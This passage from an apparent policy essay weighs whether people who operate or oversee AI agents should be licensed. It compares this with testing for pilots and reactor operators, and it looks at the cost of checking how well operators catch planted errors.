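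| Role | What the rules test | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| US airline captain | Knowledge and flying | Proficiency check at least once a year |
| US reactor operator | Knowledge and operating the plant | Operating test every year |
| US commercial drone pilot | Knowledge | Online course every two years |
| Overseer of high-risk AI in the EU, from December 2027 | No set test | No set retest |

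It is hard to know how much these tests contribute to safety. Flying has become safer partly because of better aircraft, air traffic control and accident investigation, and no country has run a randomized trial comparing licensed and unlicensed pilots. Tests do at least guarantee that someone has seen the person do the job. They also give employers a reason to provide good training, because people who learn nothing will fail.

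A licence for operating AI agents would be easiest to justify if it tested procedures. An examiner could ask a candidate to set safe permissions for an office agent, stop it during a run and report a problem to the right person. Each task takes a few minutes and has a fairly clear right answer. The test would be most useful for people who configure agents for a whole company, since one bad setting could affect everyone.

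Testing whether an individual can spot errors is much harder. If an operator needed 214 planted errors for a reliable score, as the average airport officer did in Buser and colleagues' study, and took five minutes over each, the test would last nearly 18 hours. Planting one error a week in her ordinary work would take more than four years. A regulator could instead require companies to measure their operators' catch rate as a group, which needs far fewer errors per person and does not put anyone's job at risk.

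A licence to operate AI agents would go out of date as quickly as a training course, whereas a pilot who qualifies on one type of aircraft can fly it for years. Retesting every operator after each update would be expensive, so a regulator could license only the skills that last and require a short test on the product when an update changes what the operator has to do.
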